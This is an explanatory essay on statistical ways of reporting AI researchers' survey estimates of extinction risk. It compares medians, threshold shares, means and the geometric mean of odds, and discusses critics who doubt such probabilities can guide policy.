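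The share of researchers who say 10 percent or more has some of the median's strengths. It stays the same if an answer changes from 80 to 100 percent, or if a respondent who typed 0 really meant one in a million. It also changes gradually, whereas the median can jump from one round number to the next.

A serious weakness of reporting the share who say 10 percent or more is that it treats all answers on the same side of the line alike. If that share is 38 percent, the mean could be as low as 3.8 percent (if those researchers all answered 10 and the rest answered 0) or as high as about 44 percent (if they all answered 100 and the rest answered just under 10). The share also wouldn't change if many researchers moved from 10 to 90 percent.

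### Why 10 percent?

Nothing in the survey singles out 10 percent. The five-outcome question supports a whole series of shares, and each could carry its own headline.

| Probability given to the worst outcome | Share of respondents in 2022 (%) | Share of respondents in 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 75 | at least 64 |
| 5 percent or more | at least 50 | 58 |
| 10 percent or more | 48 | 38 |
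| 25 percent or more | – | about 10 |
| 50 percent or more | 9 | – |

Of the 2,704 AI researchers who answered in 2023, 58 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, 62 percent put the chance under 10 percent, and about nine in ten put it under 25 percent. The first figure sounds alarming and the last reassuring, but they differ only in the threshold chosen and whether the writer counts the people above or below it.

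A writer who sees the results before choosing a threshold can pick the one that makes the most striking sentence, and in 2022 a threshold of 10 percent happened to give a share close to half. AI Impacts has one good defence against this suspicion, because it kept the threshold at 10 percent in 2023 and reported the new share on the five-outcome question, even though that share had fallen by ten points. A threshold carried over from an earlier survey is much harder to manipulate than one chosen anew each time.

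Saying that half of respondents answered 10 percent or more is another way of saying that the median is about 10 percent. So the 2022 dispute between "researchers say 5 percent" and "half of researchers say at least 10" was largely about which question to quote. The equivalent claim for the general question was that half of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance.

Reporting the shares at several levels leaves less room to choose which level to report, and it gives readers much more information. In 2023, the share who answered 10 percent or more on the five-outcome question was consistent with a mean anywhere from 3.8 to about 44 percent. Adding the shares who answered at least 5 percent and at least 25 percent narrows the range to between 6 and 21 percent. The low end of each range assumes that everyone answered at the bottom of their band, and the high end assumes that everyone answered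 at the top. The actual mean was 9 percent. Three shares fit into one sentence, and they show that most respondents see some risk but few see a very large one.

### "At least 10" and "more than 10"

Respondents who answered exactly 10 percent count towards "at least 10 percent" but not "more than 10 percent". There were probably many of them, so the two shares can be quite different. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same figures, although only "at least" can be right.

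The published summaries don't show how many people answered exactly 10 percent, but they do limit how many could have answered more. On the general question, 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, and at least a quarter answered 19 percent or more, so the share above 10 percent must lie between 25 and 47 percent. The slip would hardly matter if the share were close to 47 percent, but if it were close to 25 percent, "nearly half" would have to become "a quarter".

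Lowering the cutoff slightly would matter much less. At most about 3 percent of respondents to the general question chose a number between 5 and 10, so "at least 6 percent" would give nearly the same share as "at least 10 percent". Lowering it to 5 would raise the share sharply, because many people answered exactly 5 percent. A writer who uses a round number as the cutoff therefore needs to make clear whether the share includes people who gave exactly that number. This also applies when reporting the more reassuring share, those who gave low answers. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 62 percent answered "under 10 percent", but the share who answered "10 percent or less" was higher.

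A later paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), seems to make the same slip. It reports a separate survey of AI experts, but states that roughly 40 percent of AI Impacts' respondents saw a chance of more than 10 percent. If that refers to the 38 percent on the five-outcome question, it should say "at least 10 percent".

### What gets lost in the retelling

Three other changes have a larger effect on what readers learn from the headline. They are easy to confuse, but one can appear in a sentence without the others.

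The survey shows what the people who answered a question think, so reporting the result as "half of AI researchers" extends it to everyone in the field. That may be roughly right, but it needs evidence that those who replied resemble those who didn't. The New York Times essay's phrase, "half of those surveyed", is more careful but still ambiguous, because it could mean the people invited, the people who replied or the people who saw the question.

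A later version avoids most of these problems. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, attributes the 48 percent to "respondents" and quotes the five-outcome question. But it gives the number surveyed as 738, and only 559 of them answered that question. Applying the 48 percent to all 738 would give about 354 people instead of 268.

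People sometimes misreport a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as a belief that it will happen. Someone who answers 10 percent thinks the catastrophe probably won't occur. In 2022, only 9 percent of respondents to the five-outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 50 percent or more, so "half of AI researchers expect a catastrophe" would overstate the number more than fivefold. Critics of the headline make this mistake too. Sundin states the claim correctly in his summary, but a later heading reads "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which neither Harris nor Tegmark had written.

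Even saying that researchers "believe there is a 10 percent chance" may overstate what a survey shows. In a discussion of *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant found it odd that machine-learning researchers show so little alarm in public if half of them really see a risk of 10 percent or more. Another objected to treating the reported numbers as settled beliefs. A respondent who had rarely thought about the subject may have produced a figure on the spot and never acted on it. Writing that researchers "gave a 10 percent chance" reports their answer without implying how firmly they believe it.

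The direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, but some accounts of the results play down disempowerment or omit it. Harari and colleagues put it in brackets, and Tegmark and Harris's website left it out. AI Impacts accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand. Katja Grace adds that the word "extinction" may mislead more than expected, because it can suggest different causes from those of a permanent loss of human power. A researcher who expects people to survive under the control of machines could answer 50 percent and still put the chance of extinction near zero. Harris wrote on Twitter that half of the respondents saw a 10 percent chance that "EVERYONE DIES", but the survey had no question about that outcome alone.

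## The case for a single pooled probability: the mean and its rivals

The median and the threshold share describe a group of researchers. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs a single probability of that catastrophe, but the general question in 2023 produced 1,321 answers. A pooled probability combines many people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is to take the mean, which gives 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. The case for using the mean rests on how probabilities combine, so it doesn't matter that probably no respondent gave that exact answer.

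### How the mean becomes a reader's own probability

Suppose a reader who knows nothing about AI wants to rely on the ten researchers who gave the invented answers (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent). The reader thinks that one of them has weighed all the evidence correctly and that the other nine have nothing to add, but can't tell which one is right. Each researcher then has a one in ten chance of being the right one to trust.

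The law of total probability turns this into a single figure. The reader multiplies the probability of each case by the probability of a catastrophe in that case, and adds up the products:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(researcher i is right) × P(catastrophe if researcher i is right)

The first factor is always 1/10 and the second is the researcher's own answer, so the sum is 163 ÷ 10, or 16.3 percent, which is the mean. On these assumptions, the mean is the probability the reader should adopt, not a compromise between ten people who disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay about combining forecasts, defends the mean on this ground.

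The mean also fits the usual way of deciding under risk, which compares expected losses. If a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 10 units would certainly prevent it, the precaution is worth buying when the probability of catastrophe is above 10 percent. In a vote, six of the ten researchers would reject the precaution, three would buy it and one would be indifferent. A reader who used the median of 5 percent would also reject it. But a reader who gives each researcher a one in ten chance of being right expects to lose 16.3 units without the precaution, and so should buy it. If the researcher who said 80 percent is right, the expected loss from refusing is 80 units, while buying never costs more than 10.

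This works because an expected loss is proportional to the probability, so averaging the ten expected losses gives the same result as calculating one expected loss from the average probability. That isn't true of quantities that aren't proportional to the probability, such as the risk over a century when experts give yearly risks. If one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent, the mean is 5.05 percent a year, which implies a 99.4 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. But the first expert's figure makes a catastrophe practically certain over the century, and the second's implies a chance of only about 9.5 percent, so a reader who trusts them equally should say about 55 percent. The reader has to work out what each expert's view implies for the outcome that matters before averaging. A mean of answers about the long run can't be turned into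 a yearly risk afterwards.

The assumption about trust is harder to satisfy, because the ten researchers must still seem equally trustworthy after the reader has seen their answers. A reader who finds the 80 percent answer implausible and gives it half the weight of the others gets 12.9 percent instead of 16.3, and one who gives it no weight gets 9.2. Also, nobody literally believes that one of the 1,321 respondents in the real survey has the whole truth and the other 1,320 know nothing useful.

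If several experts each hold a different piece of the evidence, the right figure can lie outside the range of their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of an event that starts at 50 percent. Two experts each find independent evidence against it, so both arrive at 25 percent. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three. Together they divide the odds by nine, which gives a combined probability of 10 percent. If the starting point had been 10 percent, the same two answers of 25 percent would have combined to 50 percent. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which calculation to use, and the survey didn't ask respondents where they started or what evidence they had. The essay therefore offers the mean only as a rough rule for people who know nothing about where the numbers came from.

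### "Nearly one-in-six"

AI Impacts usually leads with the median, but its January 2024 press release used the mean and described 16.2 percent as "nearly one-in-six". That conversion is correct, since 16.2 percent is one in 6.2. The means for the other questions would have produced different fractions: about one in seven for the 100-year question, one in five for the loss-of-control question and one in eleven for the five-outcome question.

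Most respondents gave a figure below one in six, and most of the mean came from the high answers. In the invented list, the answers of 40 and 80 contribute 120 of the 163 points. Without them, the mean would be 5.4 percent, close to the median.

Under the argument for the mean, a one in ten chance that the risk is 80 percent alone adds 8 points to the reader's probability, however many people disagree. But the headline figure then depends mostly on how much trust the people with high answers deserve, and readers can't judge that from a press release that gives only the fraction.

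The mean moves towards whichever tail is longer, so it isn't inherently alarmist. In the 2023 forecasts about timing, Adamczewski found that the mean gives a higher probability than the median for early dates and a lower one for late dates. Most respondents considered the automation of all occupations by 2500 nearly certain, but a sceptical minority pulled the mean far below the median. On extinction, the answers cluster near zero, so the minority is on the high side and the mean is higher than the median.

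### Why the margin of error says so little

A sample of 1,321 people fixes the mean quite precisely. If answers are independent and each has a standard deviation of 23 points, their sum has a variance of 1,321 × 23², because variances of independent quantities add up. Taking the square root and dividing by 1,321 gives the standard error of the mean:

standard error = 23 ÷ √1,321 ≈ 0.63 percentage points

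The 95 percent margin of error is about 1.2 points, so another random sample of the same kind of respondent would very probably have had a mean between 15 and 17.4 percent. The mean and median differ by much more than that: 11.2 points, or almost 18 standard errors. The mean also ranges from 9 to 19.4 percent depending on the question. The margin of error doesn't account for the 85 percent of invited researchers who didn't take part.

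More importantly, the standard error measures how well the survey has established the average opinion. It doesn't measure how close that opinion is to the truth. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions have proved fairly accurate in other contexts, and leave open how far this applies to theirs. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. An error that everyone shares, for instance because nobody has seen a machine of the kind in question, stays in the mean at full size:

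typical error of the mean = √( shared error² + standard deviation² ÷ number of answers )

With a shared error of 5 points and 1,321 answers, the typical error is 5.04 points. A million answers would bring it down to 5.00.

The charts of the timing forecasts are easy to misread on this point. The shaded confidence band around the average curve narrowed in 2023, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample rather than to closer agreement among respondents. Adamczewski calculates that a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. His own version replaces the confidence band with one that contains the middle half of respondents.

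### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean limits the influence of the highest and lowest answers by leaving them out. With n answers in order from lowest to highest, and k of them removed at each end, the formula is:

trimmed mean = (sum of the answers from position k + 1 to position n − k) ÷ (n − 2k)

Removing one answer at each end of the invented list leaves eight answers that total 83, for a mean of 10.4 percent. Removing two at each end gives 7.2 percent, and removing three gives 5.5 percent. Removing four leaves only the two middle answers, whose mean is the median, 5 percent. A trimmed mean therefore falls somewhere between the ordinary mean and the median, depending on how many answers the analyst chooses to remove.

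Trimming removes the same number of answers from each end, but the high answers add much more to the total. In the list, removing the lowest answer, 0, leaves the total unchanged, while removing the highest, 80, cuts it almost in half. The same would happen with the real answers. The published figures for the general question in 2023 imply that the mean for the middle half of respondents is between about 5 and 14 percent, so trimming a quarter of the answers at each end would certainly lower the estimate.

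Whether trimming improves the mean depends on who gives the extreme answers. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses a lottery to argue against the mean. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Trimming solves this by removing the tenth person's answer, which brings the mean down to one in 100 million.

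Another reader offers a counterexample in which ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here trimming discards the only informed one.

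Researchers who give high probabilities of extinction could resemble the tenth person in either story, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Using a trimmed mean assumes they resemble the one in the lottery story. That is a reasonable choice where careless answers are common, but for opinions about extinction it assumes an answer to much of what people are arguing about.

### The geometric mean of odds

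The mean reacts strongly to high answers and hardly at all to differences among low ones. For people who think that one in a hundred and one in a million are very different claims, this is its main defect. The geometric mean of odds is the best-known alternative. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back to a probability:

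odds of person i = pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

Taking the ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds and then undoing the logarithm gives the same result. On the log-odds scale, moving from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is about as large a step as moving from 1 percent to 9 percent.

Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two pairs of forecasts. The first pair is 1 and 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds gives 1/891, and the square root is about 1/30, which is a pooled probability of 3.2 percent. The second pair is 0.1 and 10 percent.

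| Forecasts | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

One forecaster has become ten times more confident that the event won't happen. The mean falls by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean of odds falls by two thirds. Adamczewski finds the larger drop appealing in theory, but only if forecasters who give extreme numbers mean them. If they are just overconfident, their overconfidence determines the pooled result.

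In a simulation from the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the geometric mean of odds beat the mean under a wide range of settings. Several imaginary experts watch the same stream of evidence, and each stops at a random moment. As evidence accumulates, probabilities tend to drift towards 0 or 100 percent, so an extreme forecast usually comes from someone who watched for longer. The geometric mean of odds does well in this setup because it gives such forecasts more influence.

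In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. Those probabilities aren't necessarily right, since people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to think about it. But the finding means we can't assume that extremely low answers come from people who have seen more of the evidence, which would be the simplest argument for letting those answers dominate the pooled probability.

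The geometric mean of odds also has a logical flaw. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a pooled probability of one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97.5 percent. An analyst can scale the three figures to add to 100, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

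In the five-outcome question, for example, the means for the outcomes add up to 100, but geometric means of odds calculated separately for each outcome generally don't.

### What to do with the zeros

A more practical problem is that answers of 0 or 100 percent stop most attempts to apply the geometric mean of odds to the survey. The formula multiplies the respondents' odds together, and a probability of zero has odds of zero, so one answer of 0 would make the pooled probability 0 whatever the other 1,320 respondents answered. One answer of 100 percent would make it 100 percent. If the survey contains both answers, the formula is undefined.

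The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small number. In the invented list, which has two zeros, the result depends heavily on the number chosen.

| Value used for the two zeros | Geometric mean of odds | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 16.5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 4.4% | 16.3% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 5% |
| 0.0001% | 1.1% | 16.3% | 5% |

The data give no basis for choosing one row over another, because a respondent who typed 0 might have meant half a percent or one in a billion. Making the replacement ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by 10 raised to the share of zeros. With two zeros in ten answers, that factor is about 1.6. On the five-outcome question in 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of zero, so each such step would have divided the pooled odds by almost 1.8. Three steps, from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, would have divided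 them by more than five. An analyst could get nearly any low figure this way without changing any answer above zero.

Adamczewski ran into the same problem with the timing forecasts, where many of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 100 percent for almost any year. Rounding also gave extremely high forecasts more influence than equally extreme low ones, because a computer can store a probability of one in a billion billion but rounds one minus that probability up to exactly 1.

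He also tried winsorising, which replaces answers beyond a chosen limit with the limit. The results varied so much with the limit that he considers the method unsuitable for a headline figure, but it let him show concretely how the rules differ. For the questions about when machines will outperform people, the ordinary mean roughly matched a geometric mean of odds that treats every probability below 10 percent as 10 percent and every probability above 90 percent as 90 percent. The two are also close for the ten invented answers, where this procedure gives 17.1 percent and the mean is 16.3 percent.

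Using the mean is thus similar to refusing to believe anyone who claims to be more than 90 percent sure. Adamczewski calls that extreme distrust, since half of the respondents to the timing questions had to give the years for probabilities of 10 and 90 percent. The distrust is even more extreme for extinction, because more than half of those who answered the general question gave less than 10 percent. But most people would also think it unwise to take a typed 0 at face value.

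Adamczewski chose the median to summarize the timing forecasts. He says he has very low confidence that it is better than the mean, which he calls a reasonable option.

### How a pooling rule produced an estimate of 1.6 percent

The choice of pooling rule can decide a dispute about AI risk almost by itself. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, and argued that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude.

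Bates started from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. In a survey, 42 readers of websites that often discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step. Bates then drew one answer at random for every step, usually from six different people, multiplied the six numbers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One low answer makes the product small however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100 percent. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and roughly one in twenty was 50 percent or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6 percent.

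Critics replied that the random drawing separates estimates that belong together. Suppose one respondent gives 10 percent at every step and another gives 99 percent. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the second at 94 percent, so their mean is 47 percent. If the number for each step is drawn at random from one of the two, the mean of the products is only 2.6 percent. Nearly all the mixed cases combine estimates in a way that neither respondent believes.

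Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each person's own six answers instead.

| Method | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing people's answers nearly halves the mean, while replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds divides the result by six or more in either row. So most of the difference between 17.3 and 1.6 percent comes from the pooling rule, not from the insight about multiplying uncertain steps.

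Other critics therefore challenged the rule. If the world is equally likely to have a 50 percent risk or a 0.1 percent risk, the people in it face a risk of about 25 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.1 percent, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds would lose money. Bates replied that both rules have a plausible defence and that the spread of results matters more than any single figure. That is a fair reply, but it means that the 1.6 percent figure is no evidence against an estimate of 10 or 17 percent made by taking the arithmetic mean.

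### Which rule forecasts best

Researchers can compare the rules directly on questions whose answers become known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for each question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In the best-known comparison, Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds did better than both the mean and the median, and an "extremised" version of it did best. Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the result further towards 0 or 100 percent. This makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence, as in the example where two answers of 25 percent combine to 10 percent.

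An analyst got a similar result by testing the rules on forecasts that the public submitted to the website Metaculus. These are the Brier scores for about 850 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes.

| Pooling rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds scores best in both columns. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helps more than changing the pooling rule. The plain mean of up-to-date forecasts scores better than the geometric mean of all forecasts.

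Part of the advantage may also come from correcting a bias common on such sites. Metaculus users have tended to overestimate how likely the events they are asked about are, which favours a rule that produces lower numbers. Their forecasts were also too cautious until about 2020, which favours any rule that pushes forecasts towards the extremes. When another analyst extremised both the mean and the geometric mean of odds by the amount that suited each best, their Brier scores were the same. The geometric mean of odds did slightly better only on a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely.

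Each pooling rule corresponds to one of these two scores. Suppose one forecaster says 10 percent, another says 50, and a reader could pick one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the mean of 30 percent improves on the average result of picking at random by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the logarithmic score, the largest guaranteed improvement comes from 25 percent, the geometric mean of odds. The logarithmic score distinguishes sharply between forecasts of 0.01 percent and 1 percent, while the Brier score barely does. A reader who cares about that distinction has a reason to pool odds, and one to whom both numbers mean "very unlikely" can use the mean.

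None of this evidence applies easily to human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be able to score the forecasts, and a question without a time limit can never be resolved as "no". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophe from AI, and recommends tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

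Forecasters on Metaculus can also revise their numbers as news comes in and later learn how well they did, whereas survey respondents gave one number. David Seaver's 1978 experiment, in which groups of four answered 100 general-knowledge questions, found little difference between the mean and the geometric mean of odds, but the individual probabilities all lay between 5 and 95 percent. The two rules diverge when answers get close to zero. Many answers about extinction are in that range, where forecasters have the fewest resolved questions to learn from.

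Extremising is the riskiest method to borrow. With the zeros set at 0.1 percent, the geometric mean of odds for the ten invented answers is 4.4 percent, and extremising it by raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5 lowers it to 1 percent. This adjustment would be right if the researchers had independent reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, but it counts the same reasons several times if they have all read the same few arguments.

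### A precedent from reactors and earthquakes

Nuclear engineers had to choose between medians and means long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to count, and estimates of their frequency can span orders of magnitude. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history of its efforts to say how safe is safe enough, begins when regulators had no method for calculating such risks. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended numerical goals. It acknowledged that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers would provide a standard for that judgement. Its 1980 proposals included a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 years of a reactor's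 operation.

Whether a plant meets such a goal can depend on the summary. Analysts often describe their uncertainty about an accident rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean is then always above the median:

mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

Suppose that the median estimate for a plant is 5 fuel melts per 100,000 years, and that the analysts see a 5 percent chance that the true rate is more than ten times as high. Then σ is about 1.4, and the mean is 2.7 times the median, or 13 per 100,000 years. The proposed goal is equivalent to 10 per 100,000 years, so the plant would meet it if judged by the median but not if judged by the mean.

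In its 1986 policy statement, the NRC adopted mean estimates for comparing plants with its goals for the risk of death, in line with customary practice in cost-benefit analysis. It said that analysts still had to quantify and understand the important uncertainties.

Earthquake specialists reopened the argument in the journal *Earthquake Spectra* in 2005. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected that, for very rare and violent shaking, a few extreme models with little weight can dominate the mean. They preferred that engineers openly choose a percentile of the estimates based on how cautious the engineers wanted to be. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean as the right basis for decisions about risk. People who prefer 5 percent for AI and those who prefer 16 percent disagree about much the same thing, whether a minority of alarming estimates should be able to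 determine the figure that everyone else uses.

The advisory committee's 1980 proposal also shows that a regulator can be cautious without raising the probability. The committee wanted rare accidents with many early deaths to count for somewhat more than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. It gave the deaths in those rare accidents more weight and didn't change the estimated frequency. A government that wants to be especially careful about extinction can give extinction more weight in the same way, so it doesn't need to choose a pooling rule that gives a high probability in order to be cautious.

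The method used to estimate reactor risk doesn't carry over to the AI surveys. Engineers can break a reactor accident into failures of pumps, valves and operators, and check at least some of those failure rates against experience. Each respondent to the general question gives one number for the whole chain of events, so the mean of the 1,321 answers has no parts that can be tested separately.

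## The case against a headline probability

Several critics think the survey answers are worthless as estimates, which would make the choice between the median, the threshold share and the mean matter less. In their view, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent has no data, theory or track record to support that number, and combining 1,321 such answers doesn't make them any better supported. Some people who publish their own estimates partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent. He also says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

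### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take the 2023 ESPAI. He declined after reading the questions, and told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions ask respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich said almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

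The five-outcome question assumes that such machines will be built, and this affects how to report the answers. If a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will ever be built, and answers 10 percent for the worst outcome, the chance that they will be built and lead to that outcome is 5 percent. A headline that gives the 10 percent without the assumption doubles the researcher's estimate. But the direct extinction questions don't include the assumption and drew higher answers on average, so it can't explain why so many researchers gave high figures.

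Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts didn't ask them to justify their predictions. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives him some support. Of its respondents, who work in AI or AI safety, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. This is one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe.

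Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the ESPAI and later regretted it. He objects that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, and that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

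### Narayanan and Kapoor on what could justify a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without evidence. They think governments in particular need such evidence, because a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to help private companies.

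One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, and a different choice of comparison group might change the result by 20 percent. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

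A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Forecasters can't make this kind of calculation for AI, because the unknowns concern technology and governance, not a physical system.

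Without comparable cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement, and their judgements about AI differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same but never reports less than 1 percent. F is better, but their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1 percent, which is one event in a hundred if all probabilities are equally common.

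Let ε be the floor, here 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1 per event, so over N events its typical effect on the average is √(0.1 ÷ N). That has to be smaller than F's advantage before anyone can detect the advantage, which requires roughly this many events:

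logarithmic score: N ≈ 1 ÷ ε⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: N ≈ 1 ÷ ε⁶ = 1 trillion

This argument implies that a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent record, but its enormous totals depend on a set-up in which F and G forecast different events and 99 percent of the events don't help distinguish them. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer events. Suppose that G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1 percent were right each time, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so G's figures are probably too high. Such a test could reveal a general habit of exaggerating rare dangers, but passing it wouldn't show that a forecaster also judges AI well, because extinction caused by AI may be too unlike the events in the test.

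Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect pooling to help either, since the respondents may all share a bias. They suggest that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and those who believe in its power have reason to fear it. Neither a larger sample nor a 100 percent response rate would remove this bias from the mean, because it affects who enters the field. But its size is unknown and its direction uncertain, since people who choose a career in AI may also be inclined to think well of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

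They conclude that aggregate numbers from a survey of researchers are "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". Because billions of lives are at stake, a cost-benefit analysis that assumes even a 1 percent risk could justify stopping AI development, although nobody can defend the 1 percent figure. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

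Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sound policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against probability estimates is therefore stronger than their case against restrictions.

Another reader pointed out that even a good forecast wouldn't show how much a precaution would lower the risk, which a government needs to know when considering one. The ESPAI questions don't specify what precautions to assume, so an answer of 5 percent could be the risk if nobody tries to prevent a catastrophe or the risk that remains after enormous efforts. Someone who puts 5 percent into a cost-benefit calculation would have to guess which one the respondent meant.

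### The UCL survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) object to asking for predictions at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they write that surveys of this kind "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". They argue that the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and gives them no chance to describe the risks in other terms. They cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed.

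A headline probability hides the range of respondents' views, though the published responses show the full spread. Each response is still a single probability, which hides how uncertain that person is. One researcher may answer 10 percent after years of thought and another because they have no idea. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside AI labs, a figure of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

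O'Donovan and colleagues therefore ran a different kind of survey. They published their first findings in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and the analysis of researchers' worries a year later. They looked for respondents on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The papers had 165,226 authors, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

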